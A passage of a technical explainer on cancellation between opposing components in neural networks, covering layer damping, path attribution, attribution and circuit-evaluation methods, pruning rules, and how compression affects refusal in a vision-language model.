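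Closed neurons of this type accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping in the ten models. The share can exceed 100% because similar neurons with open gates amplify what they read, which offsets some of the damping. Models without gates, such as GPT-2, also damp their input, but through active neurons whose output weights point against their input weights.

To test the explanation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the negative gate values to zero in one MLP at a time, leaving its input unchanged. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the damping vanished and the average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.18 to −0.03. In Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine rose from −0.22 to +0.03. They acknowledge that this test comes close to restating their finding, since they had already traced most of the damping to these values.

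Their training experiment is more convincing, because it gave the network a chance to rebuild the damping by other means. They trained both models further while gradually reducing the negative gate values to zero. The cosines ended at +0.02 and +0.15, compared with −0.17 and −0.18 in copies trained without the change. The altered models also predicted text worse, by 0.17 and 0.34 nats per token. Damage alone doesn't explain the result, because the layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B still opposed each other when they made the model equally worse in two other ways that kept the leak.

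Evidence from models trained from scratch is more limited. With one training recipe for a very small model, three runs with the leak had cosines of about −0.03. Of four runs without the leak, three had positive cosines and one still showed cancellation. With two other recipes, even the models with the leak showed no cancellation.

The leak can also explain why only neighboring layers oppose each other. An MLP damps a write from two layers back at 90% to 95% of the rate for a write from the previous layer. But by then the layer in between has usually removed part of the older write, and attention tends to add more in the same direction. These changes bring the balance close to zero, so the pattern can arise without each layer responding specifically to what the previous layer just wrote.

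The damping may still be useful. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan added back the part of a write that an MLP had removed, predictions worsened 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as when they added an equally large piece of another document's write. This could be because the MLP had removed something that was wrong or because later layers had adapted to a stream without it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

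Damping changes with the signal it opposes, as the output of GPT-2's negative heads does, so a layer also damps errors that enter the residual stream before it. Partial cancellation between adjacent layers therefore does not by itself mean that the behavior they produce is fragile.

### Cancellation between paths

Opposition can also hide inside a single neuron's effect. Liu and colleagues measured it between paths, where a path is a chain of neurons from input to output with one neuron in each layer. To calculate a path's contribution, they start from a baseline input, such as a black image, and move to the actual input in small steps. At each step, they multiply the change in the input by the slope of every link in the chain, which is how strongly each neuron responds to the one before it. They then add up the steps:

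C = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂Aₙ) (∂Aₙ/∂Aₙ₋₁) … (∂A₁/∂x) (x − x′) dα

Here x′ is the baseline value of the input where the path starts, x is its actual value, α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x, A₁ to Aₙ are the activations of the neurons along the path, and y is the output. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output.

Their toy network calculates d = a + b − ab. Each input reaches the output directly and also through a neuron c, which computes the product ab. With a baseline of zero, the direct paths contribute a and b. When both inputs are scaled by α, the slope of the product with respect to a is αb, so the path from a through c contributes −∫₀¹ αab dα = −ab/2. The path from b through c contributes the same amount.

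When a = 1 and b = 2, the direct paths contribute +1 and +2 and the paths through c contribute −1 each, so the output is 1. The two paths from a cancel exactly, so a has a net contribution of zero even though it is active. The cancellation ratio is 5 if we count each path separately but 1 if we first add up the paths from each input, because b alone then appears to produce the whole output.

The same thing happens in the digit-recognizing network with the neuron that responds to images of 3 but adds almost nothing to the score for "3". On those images, its positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where it strongly raised or lowered another digit's score. Liu and colleagues had searched for a neuron that was often active but whose activity was a poor guide to its contribution, so the example shows that such neurons exist, but not that they are common.

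They found similar patterns in two other networks. In a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, they examined paths through one head in an early layer and one in a later layer. For each of the four image classes they studied, the positive and negative contributions from these paths were similar in total size and nearly cancelled, leaving a small net contribution. In a model they fitted to recordings from a mouse's retina, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. The inhibitory paths became active briefly, just as excitation peaked, which suggests that they sharpen the cell's response.

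The case for meaningful cancellation is also strongest in the retina. Biologists have long known that inhibition there cancels excitation in uniform parts of an image but not at edges, which is how the eye picks out edges. The cancellation therefore depends on the input in the way the task requires. Liu and colleagues have no comparable result for language models, since all their evidence comes from small image networks, the vision transformer and the retina model. Their method would also need far more memory to trace paths through single neurons in a language model. Storing the slopes between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

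### What to compare a cancellation with

Some cancellation arises by chance. If a margin is the sum of n contributions of equal size with random signs, the total is typically about √n times the size of one contribution, so the cancellation ratio is also about √n. For the 1,189 terms in Qwen3-4B, that would be about 34. Contributions of unequal size lower the ratio because a few large ones dominate. Even so, a ratio of 10 or 20 across a whole model is not evidence that training made some parts oppose others. Neither is the threefold rise in the ratio that Liu and colleagues found when they split connections into paths, because random signs would also produce a rise.

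Patrawala and colleagues compared their cosines with two versions of chance. Cosines between random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions vary around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.016. Cosines between writes from adjacent layers at different tokens average −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The observed average of −0.2 is far outside both ranges, which rules out coincidence. But both comparisons treat the two layers as independent, so they can't show whether the next layer reacts to the previous one or both follow a common cause. The evidence for a reaction comes from the scaling experiment. Only a substitute write can test whether the reaction depends on content.

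Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, used a third kind of comparison, keeping all of an MLP's input and output weights but shuffling which output weights belonged to which neuron. In the largest model they trained, which has 405 million parameters and no gates, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they read, up from the half expected by chance before training. The trained pairing differed from every shuffled version they drew, so training must have produced it. Small models trained on the same words in random order didn't develop strongly opposed neurons, so the opposition also depends on the structure of language. It is still generic, because most of an MLP's neurons write against whatever activates them. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this opposition.

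They also measured how much of this opposition reaches the output, and found that only about one neuron in twelve changed the scores of possible next tokens by more than a quarter of the margin between the top two. For most neurons, the effect stayed in the stream, where later layers read it. The number of opposing neurons or layers is therefore a poor guide to how much cancellation there is in a given margin.

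In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger of the two chat models in the table, the average layer in the range studied damps the previous layer's write by 29% and a random vector by about 25%. Finding that a layer removes a quarter of the signal that leads to a refusal therefore wouldn't show that the layer is responding to the signal's content, because the average layer damps a random vector by about as much.

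## Why attribution scores and single ablations misjudge cancelling parts

An attribution method scores each part of a network on its share in an output. Suppose a component adds 5 to a margin and later layers remove 4 in response. The component's share could be 5 (its direct effect) or 1 (its total effect). Researchers can measure either but can easily mistake one for the other, and some quick estimates match neither.

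### Credit for an erased write

Direct logit attribution scores a component by its contribution to the margin. A high score suggests that the component helped decide the output, but this is wrong if a later component erases what it wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads. To see how much of a head's output survives, they used the projection ratio

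PR(a, b) = (a·b) / ‖b‖²

where b is the head's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head L0H2's output stayed at about 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer produced outputs that opposed it, and together they removed a median of 91% of it. To check that this removal depended on L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the values these heads read, leaving their attention unchanged, and the ratio stayed at 0.91.

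Erasure makes attribution scores misleading. Across 30 samples, Janiak and colleagues computed contributions to the margin between the model's two likeliest next tokens. The more L0H2 appeared to shift the margin toward one token, the more the erasing heads shifted it toward the other (correlation −0.70). On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's contribution.

One of the prompts Janiak and colleagues tested was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model predicts "bottom" over "top" by a margin of 1.07, and direct logit attribution credits L0H2 with a substantial part of that margin. But when they fed L0H2 unrelated text instead, its contribution hardly changed in 300 trials. The head pushes "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. The same test sharply changed the contributions of the other heads that scored highest on their prompts.

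Janiak and colleagues searched for tokens that line up with L0H2's output, so their example shows that the mistake is possible, not that it is common. Measuring L0H2's contribution relative to its average output would also have avoided the mistake, because the head writes much the same thing on any text and its contribution would be close to zero. That baseline wouldn't help with erased output that varies from prompt to prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious contributions average out, and measuring total effects.

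### Gradients that miss a component

Activation patching measures a component's total effect. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the component's output with its output on a reference prompt, and let later components react. Each component needs its own run, which is too slow for large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a single 1,024-token prompt.

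Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If a component's output is n on the prompt and n′ on the reference prompt, the estimate is

(n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

where L is the number to be explained and ∂L/∂n is its gradient, the rate at which L changes with n. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same over the entire change from n to n′.

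Attribution scores that multiply a gradient by an activation assume that effects are linear, which is risky when parts cancel. Suppose a head adds x to the margin and, in response, a later head subtracts 0.6x + 0.04x². At x = 5, the later head subtracts 4, so the first head's total effect is 1. But at that point, each small increase in x makes the later head subtract an equal additional amount, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 and the estimated effect is 0 × 5 = 0. The method estimates the later head's response as 5 instead of 4, and this 25% error is as large as the first head's total effect. Kramár and colleagues warn that such errors can make an estimate orders of magnitude too small.

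Underestimates do more harm here than overestimates because researchers typically use attribution patching to choose which components to test with activation patching. These tests reveal when a component's score was too high, but researchers don't test the components that scored zero.

The remedy proposed by Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop, recomputes the estimate once for each of the network's L layers, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's output:

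score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with one layer blocked|

In a 10-layer network, blocking the later head's layer in the example removes the reaction and gives an estimate of 5. Blocking any other layer still gives 0, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56. This is well below the true effect of 1, but it may be enough to shortlist the head being scored. With 36 layers, the score would be only 0.14, so an effect hidden by a reaction in a single layer is harder to detect in a deep network.

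GradDrop needs L backward passes instead of one, or about L/2 if intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues tested it in Pythia 12B on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. It greatly improved the ranking of the important neurons that the plain method had missed by the most. For two of the three neurons they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Later components had cancelled most of the direct effect of these two neurons. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why the plain method missed it, though two opposing indirect effects could.

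GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the balance between opposing contributions that hides a component on one prompt is usually different on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend their full method, AtP*, mainly for single pairs of prompts. AtP* combines GradDrop with a separate correction for attention, and that correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention heads.

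### Positive and negative inputs

Other methods score the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Many of them work backward from the output and divide each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. The simplest rule divides the score in proportion to what each one supplied. If a neuron receives +12 and −10 from two others, outputs 2 and has a score of 2, those two neurons get scores of +12 and −10. These scores are accurate, but over many layers they can become very large and hard to interpret.

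The proportional rule also fails on neurons that output zero. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If it receives +10 and −12, it outputs zero and has no score to pass back. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, even though the neuron would output 10 without the −12.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes two rules that treat positive and negative inputs as separate groups. One of them, the αβ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gives the positive inputs α times the neuron's score and the negative inputs −β times the score, with α − β = 1 so that the total is preserved. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron that receives +12 and −10 passes back +4 and −2.

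This keeps the scores manageable but hides how much cancellation there was. A neuron that receives +3 and −1 also outputs 2 and passes back +4 and −2. For any neuron with inputs of both signs, the rule sets the cancellation ratio to α + β, here 3, although the true ratio is 11 for the earlier neuron and 2 for this one. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative inputs get a score of zero.

The other rule, RevealCancel from the DeepLIFT method, measures how much each group changes the neuron's output, averaged over adding that group first and adding it second. For the silent neuron, the positive group raises the output by 10 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so it scores +5. The negative group changes nothing if it comes first and lowers the output by 10 if it comes second, so it scores −5. The rule reveals an opposition that the other two miss, but its scores don't equal the amounts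 the inputs supplied. Amounts of +12 and −10 get scores of +7 and −5, which lowers the ratio from 11 to 6.

Formal standards for attribution don't settle which answer is best. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) separate the effects that an input has alone from those that several inputs have only in combination. They set three principles:

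- An input's independent effect goes entirely to that input.
- A combined effect goes only to the inputs that take part in it.
- The shares of a combined effect add up to the whole effect.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy all three principles. Shapley values average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, and integrated gradients average the gradient as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. For the silent neuron, with a baseline of zero, Shapley values give +5 and −5. Integrated gradients give 0 and 0 because the neuron stays silent along the whole path, so a method can satisfy all three principles and still fail to show a complete cancellation.

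### Averages and rankings

A component that contributes +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half has an average score of zero. To avoid missing such components, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts. They also score each component separately at each token position, so opposite signs at different positions don't cancel. But taking absolute values gives this component a score of 3, the same as one that contributes +3 on every prompt or one that contributes −3 on every prompt. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would avoid both problems.

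The same choice arises when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that produces a behavior. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, starts from a quantity called faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the margin when every component outside the circuit takes its value from a contrasting prompt, m(nothing) is the margin when every component does, and m(model) is the intact model's margin. The benchmark uses the method's ranking to build circuits of increasing size. CPR is the average of f over these circuits, and higher is better. CMD is the average of |1 − f|, and 0 is best.

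Suppose a model has three components that contribute +12, −10 and +1, for a margin of 3, and that removed components contribute zero:

| Ranking | f with one component | f with two | f with three | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By signed score (+12, +1, −10) | 4.00 | 4.33 | 1.00 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| By size (+12, −10, +1) | 4.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.11 |

The signed ranking does better on CPR because it adds the opposing component last. The ranking by size does better on CMD because it adds that component early, which keeps the margin closer to the real one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts that make a model perform well and CMD to explain everything the model does, including undesirable behavior.

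However, CMD doesn't always give better scores to methods that find opposing components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method which correctly gives a negative component a large score will place it early in the circuit, where it can lower f. With contributions of −10, +9 and +4, the margin is again 3, but ranking by size now puts the −10 first. The size ranking has a CMD of 1.89, worse than the signed ranking's 1.78.

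### Cancellation between training examples

Scores can also cancel when researchers trace a prediction back to the training data. TracIn measures how well the loss gradients of a training example and a test example align at several stages of training. Learning from the training example improved the prediction on the test example if the gradients align, and made it worse if they point in opposite directions.

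Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found that many of these scores are large but cancel across the training set. They attribute this to parameters that nearly all examples share. One kind is the bias, a constant that a neuron adds whatever its input. Every example pushes the biases up or down, but the pushes mostly cancel and the biases barely move. To measure this for a group of parameters W, Yeh and colleagues define

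C(W) = Σ G / Σ Δ

where G is the summed size of the pushes from all training examples at one stage, and Δ is how far W actually moved. This is a close relative of the cancellation ratio, with training examples in place of components.

In a small network that classifies news articles, C was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the roughly 21,000 other weights outside the word embeddings. The biases received 12% more total push than these weights but moved only a sixth as far. High values are expected because the pushes on any parameter nearly sum to zero once training has converged, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than the high values themselves.

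Yeh and colleagues then deleted the training examples that TracIn ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how its score for the correct class changed. Deleting supporting examples should lower this score, and deleting opposing ones should raise it. When the TracIn calculation included the biases, the average change was −0.036 for supporting examples and +0.011 for opposing ones. When it left the biases out, the examples it picked had more influence, and the changes were −0.065 and +0.046.

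Later layers had a similar problem because different examples produce gradients that are more alike there. Researchers often use only the last layer to save computation. In this network, deleting the opposing examples identified using the last layer lowered the score by 0.032 instead of raising it. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose using only the first layer, the word embeddings. This method counts only words that both texts contain, but each word's gradient still reflects its context because it has passed back through every later layer. In a classifier of toxic comments, deleting the supporting examples identified with this method lowered the score by 0.100, compared with 0.013 for those identified using the last layer. Yeh and colleagues caution that the last-layer finding may not apply to models that generate text.

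### Removing parts alone and together

Single ablations can mislead when contributions cancel, although they seem safer than attribution scores because they measure the effect of actually changing the network. If two components make fixed contributions of +12 and −10 to a margin of 2, removing the first lowers the margin to −10 and removing the second raises it to 12, so each looks decisive. Removing both lowers it only to 0, so the pair looks minor. These results are consistent as long as neither component reacts to the other, because the separate changes of −12 and +10 add up to the joint change of −2.

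If one component reacts to the other, the effects of removing each one separately no longer sum to the effect of removing both. In the earlier example of self-repair, the first component writes +10 and the second writes −0.7 times whatever the first writes, which leaves a margin of 3. Removing the first lowers the margin by 3, and removing the second raises it by 7. These changes sum to a rise of 4, but removing both components lowers the margin by 3. A researcher can discover the joint effect only by removing them together.

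Shapley values can combine the separate and joint results by averaging each component's contribution over both orders in which the two can be added. The first component raises the margin by 10 when added to an empty network, but by only 3 when the second is already there, for an average of 6.5. The second component reacts to the first, so it contributes nothing if added first and −7 if added second, for an average of −3.5.

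| Method | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | +10 | −7 | +3 |
| Single ablation | +3 | −7 | −4 |
| Shapley value | +6.5 | −3.5 | +3 |

The single-ablation effects don't add up to the margin, and their sum has the wrong sign. Direct contributions and Shapley values both add up to the margin, but they give different measures of cancellation, with a ratio of 5.7 for direct contributions and 3.3 for Shapley values. Comparing two behaviors therefore requires using the same method for both.

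Single ablations can also credit the same effect several times. In an example from Deng and colleagues' 2023 paper, a network scores a photograph as a study room by adding 3 if it contains a book and another 2 if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp. A photograph with all three scores 5. Removing the book lowers the score by 5, and removing either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2, so the three drops add up to 9. Shapley values divide the shared 2 equally, so the book gets 3.67 and the others 0.67 each.

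Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a whole model, since n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Even if GPT-2 small is divided into just 157 parts (its heads, its MLPs and the input), there are about 10⁴⁷. Researchers can sample instead. Kramár and colleagues describe a method that replaces random sets of components, including each one with probability p, and compares the average result with and without a given component. If components interact only in pairs, the expected score is

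single effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with the others)

They treat the second term as an error because they want the single effect. But at p = ½, the formula gives the Shapley value. The two components in the example above have an interaction of −7, which is the joint change of −3 minus the expected change of +4. The first component's score is then −3 − 3.5 = −6.5. This score measures the change from removing the component, so it matches a Shapley value of +6.5.

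Replacing components in fixed groups takes less compute but can miss components that cancel. If components with effects of +12 and −10 fall in the same group, the group's effect is only +2, and a search that starts with the most influential groups may never examine them. Replacing random sets of components separates the two in some runs. Kramár and colleagues also use random sets to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component their shortlist missed.

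### Circuits that pass because their errors offset

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if it omits important components. Suppose a model's components contribute +12, −10, +5 and −5, for a margin of 2. A circuit made of only the first two also has a margin of 2, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though each omitted contribution is larger in magnitude than the margin. If a later change to the model halved only the omitted +5, the margin would fall to −0.5 and the behavior would reverse. A researcher who relied on the circuit would not have expected this.

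Errors can also offset each other across prompts or circuit sizes. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.8 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest averages exactly 1. CMD doesn't detect this when it is computed from faithfulness already averaged over prompts. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that in CPR, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can also make up for low faithfulness at others, because faithfulness has no upper limit.

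Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which is based on the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. A large margin for the right answer on one prompt can't compensate for a wrong answer on another. But compactness doesn't depend on the size of the margin. If contributions of +12 and −10 produce the correct margin of 2, a circuit that drops the −10 and has a margin of 12 scores as well as one that keeps both.

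### Scoring parts jointly

Arora and colleagues' own method learns the scores instead of calculating them one component at a time. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
2. Turn the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting higher weights.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed with its value from a contrasting prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the output and a weight of 0 replaces it.
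4. Raise the scores of components that improve the result more than average, and lower the others.

The method therefore tests each component while many others are partly or wholly missing. It produces a single ranking for circuits of every size, whereas older mask-learning methods need a separate training run for each size.

On the benchmark's hidden test, which covers 12 task-model combinations with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Matryoshka attribution reached an average CPR of 5.6 when scoring connections between components, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The intact model has a faithfulness of 1, so a circuit can exceed 1 only if leaving out components increases the margin. A CPR of 5.6 therefore shows that the method is very good at excluding opposing components, but it doesn't show that the resulting circuits account for the model's actual margin.

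A comparison of training objectives supports this reading. Arora and colleagues, this time scoring whole components, trained the method either to maximize the margin or to reproduce the intact model's predictions. Averaged over ten tasks, CPR was 1.67 with the first objective and 0.98 with the second, while compactness was 0.52 with both. The higher CPR thus came from larger margins.

On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, single interventions and integrated gradients mistakenly ranked L9H6, one of the three name movers, among the least helpful components. Matryoshka attribution and other mask-learning methods, which score components jointly, scored it highly. Arora and colleagues don't explain the difference. Self-repair is a plausible cause, since removing L9H6 alone weakens the negative heads' opposing contributions, whereas a mask has often removed those heads already.

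Single interventions aren't generally poor, however. Across the benchmark, they ranked whole components in broadly the same order as Matryoshka attribution. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution mainly about MLPs, not attention heads. Results also depend on what replaces a removed component. Several gradient methods that did well with replacement values from a contrasting prompt did much worse when Arora and colleagues used zeros instead.

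Matryoshka scores can't be used to calculate a cancellation ratio because their total is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Arora and colleagues see this as an advantage. They cite a proof that methods can do no better than guessing how a model will respond to local changes if their scores must add up to the output and they treat sums of models consistently. To measure cancellation, researchers could use the learned ranking to choose components, then directly measure their contributions and the effect of ablating them together.

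### Inhibition in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the parts of a network that were active on a prompt, with signed links for how much each part contributed to the next. Inhibition appears as a negative link only if the method traces the route by which one part inhibits another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits of single neurons with relevance patching, a form of attribution patching with a modified gradient. According to Arora and colleagues, this gradient treats the attention weights as constants, so it misses effects that work by changing where a head attends.

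GPT-2's copy suppression works this way, because the name movers affect L10H7 by changing where it attends. With attention weights held constant, L10H7 still gets a negative score but has no link to the name movers that triggered it. The name movers get credit for their full direct effect, as if nothing had reacted to them. In GELU-4L, however, the erasing heads respond to L0H2 through the values they read. The modified gradient traces this path, so their reaction would appear as a negative link. Some related methods, including AttnLRP, also trace effects on attention. AttnLRP also scored L9H6 highly.

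Complete inhibition is harder to show than partial inhibition. If a graph measures activity from zero, it leaves out a fully silenced neuron, because that neuron contributes nothing, and so it also leaves out the link that silenced it. A partly silenced neuron stays in the graph, along with its negative link.

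## What pruning, rounding and noise do to a balance

Compressing a model changes many of its weights at once. Whether this upsets a margin made of +12 and −10 depends on how the damage falls on the two sides. If the supporting side loses a fraction p of its size and the opposing side a fraction q, the new margin is

12(1 − p) − 10(1 − q) = 2 − 12p + 10q

Suppose a decision rests on a supporting contribution of +12 and an opposing contribution of −10, which leaves a margin of 2. If only the supporting side weakens, a loss of more than about 17% flips the decision. If both sides shrink by the same fraction, the margin shrinks by that fraction too but never changes sign. If only the opposing side weakens, the behavior gets stronger. Halving the −10, for example, raises the margin from 2 to 7. Mixed cases fall in between. If the opposing side loses 10%, the supporting side can lose 25% before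 the decision flips.

For a cancellation ratio of R, the largest loss on the supporting side alone that a decision can survive is

2 / (R + 1)

The net effect disappears once 1/6 of the support is lost when R is 11. With no cancellation, all of the support would have to be lost. When damage shrinks the supporting side, an opposing part that reacts to what it opposes, like the negative heads in GPT-2 small, shrinks too.

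### Random errors

Rounding and noise don't single out one side. Suppose each contribution cᵢ has an independent random error with a standard deviation of s times its size. The standard deviation of the margin is then

s × √(c₁² + c₂² + …)

For one +12 and one −10, this is s√244, or 15.6s. If the same totals come from twelve contributions of +1 and ten of −1, it is only s√22, or 4.7s, because errors in many small terms mostly average out. With normally distributed errors of 10%, the decision flips this often:

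| Contributions | Cancellation ratio | Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One +2 | 1 | 2s | Practically zero |
| One +12, one −10 | 11 | 15.6s | 10% |
| Twelve +1, ten −1 | 11 | 4.7s | 0.001% |

For n contributions of equal size, each with relative error s, the relative error of the margin is s × R/√n, so a high ratio R does the most harm when there are few contributions. When R is at its chance level of √n, the margin's relative error is s, the same as for a single contribution. A ratio of about 34 in Qwen3-4B, which is the chance level for that model, would therefore add no fragility of this kind.

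If the relative errors in +12 and −10 have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the sum is s√(244 − 240r). This is 2s when the relative errors are identical, the same as for a single +2, but it is still 5.3s at a correlation of 0.9. When the relative errors are exactly opposite, it is 22s, the worst case under the bound from numerical analysis.

All of this assumes that errors grow with the contributions. But noise added directly to the final vector shifts the margin by an amount that doesn't depend on P or N, so contributions of +12 and −10 are exactly as stable as a single +2. Noise added earlier can still upset a balance by changing what later components write.

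### Pruning weights that cancel

Pruning methods must estimate which weights a network can do without. Suppose contributions of +12 and −10 add up to an output of 2, and the error from pruning is half the square of the change in output. Removing the +12 gives an error of ½ × 12², or 72, and removing the −10 gives an error of 50. Removing both changes the output by only 2, so the error is 2. The separate errors add up to 122, and the difference of −120 comes from the interaction between the two removals.

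In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by how much their removal would raise the error instead of by their size. For a fully trained network, the rise is approximately

½ × Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

where δᵢ is the change in weight i and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the error for every pair of weights. The diagonal entries describe each weight alone and the others describe pairs. If +12 and −10 are weights that each multiply an input of 1, every entry of H is 1, and the full formula gives ½ × (144 + 100 − 240) = 2. To save computation, Optimal Brain Damage drops everything off the diagonal, which gives 122. The same shortcut errs in the other direction for weights that push the same way: removing +12 and +10 really costs 242, and the estimate is again 122.

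These interactions are rarely negligible. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork reported that many off-diagonal entries were comparable to the diagonal ones in every problem they had investigated. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian. It gives weight q the score

w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is large if the other weights can make up for the loss of q. It then removes the weight with the lowest score and adjusts all the others. In the example, it could delete the +12 and change the −10 to +2, leaving the output as it was and lowering the ratio from 11 to 1. This works exactly only if the inputs to the two weights always rise and fall together. If they vary separately from one prompt to the next, one weight can't do the work of both.

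Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the difference on a nine-weight network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one Optimal Brain Damage selects, left a network that could not learn XOR even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a third weight and adjusted the rest, and the resulting network made no errors. On three larger benchmark problems, networks pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon had 14, 15 and 4 weights and matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights, respectively.

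Optimal Brain Surgeon still chooses one weight at a time, so it can miss a pair that is cheap to remove only together. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, choose the whole set jointly and look for removals whose effects cancel. Their search starts from a rough selection and swaps weights in and out while the estimated cost falls. Suppose the contributions are +12, −10, +5 and +4, and two have to go:

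1. Removing the two smallest, +5 and +4, costs 40.5.
2. Swapping the +4 for the −10 lowers the cost to 12.5.
3. Swapping the +5 for the +12 lowers it to 2.

The remaining +5 and +4 don't cancel at all. Yu and colleagues found that their selection method beat others when they removed a large share of the weights. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) extends the idea to much larger networks.

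Removing a cancelling pair of weights is safe only on inputs where the two cancel. Pruning methods estimate the damage from removing weights using sample text, which may contain few harmful requests. Suppose two weights contribute +12 and −10 to the refusal margin on most text, but the −10 shrinks to −3 on harmful requests. Deleting both weights then lowers the margin by 9 on those requests while barely affecting results on the sample.

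Wanda, a common pruning method for language models, does not use the Hessian. It scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* that this approximately minimizes the change in a layer's output if the inputs are uncorrelated. The score ignores sign, so two large opposing weights, such as +12 and −10, both survive. The risk is greater when one side consists of many small weights. If twelve weights of +1 oppose a single −10, Wanda deletes the small ones first, and losing three of them changes the margin from +2 to −1. If the small weights are on the side that opposes the behavior, the same pruning strengthens it.

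### Refusal in compressed models

Elluru and colleagues tested refusal in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They wrote 420 harmful inputs in 38 categories, each paired with a harmless counterpart, and had another model judge whether each answer was a coherent refusal, a coherent harmful answer or nonsense. They compared Wanda pruning with NF4, a format that stores each weight in four bits:

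| Compression | Genuine refusals | Compliance | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| NF4 | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |
| Wanda, 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

Refusals drop sharply between 30% and 50% pruning, but compliance drops too, because the model mostly stops writing sensible answers. If pruning had only flipped the refusal margin, compliance would have risen. Milder pruning shows some sign of a shift from refusing to complying, but the shift is only 3.4 percentage points at 30%. NF4 quantization preserves refusal about as well as 20% to 30% pruning, and much better than 50% pruning.

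They also looked for the components responsible by swapping each one's output between a harmful input and its counterpart, then measuring how far the margin between tokens such as "Sorry" and tokens such as "Sure" moved. The projector, which passes image information to the language model, ranked highest, followed by attention in layers 13 and 14. Pruning half the weights in the 30 top-ranked components left genuine refusals at 32.5%, about the same as pruning random sets of 30 (32.6%). Pruning the other 51 components lowered genuine refusals further, to 27.7%, but it also made 12.6% of answers incoherent.

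If the top 30 components had been the supporting side of a precarious balance, damaging them should have prevented far more refusals than damaging a random set. The result counts somewhat against such a balance, though redundancy or self-repair could also have protected refusal. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread along a pathway through the middle layers. They didn't add up positive and negative contributions to the refusal margin, and a ranking based on swapping one component at a time can be wrong when later components change in response to the swap.

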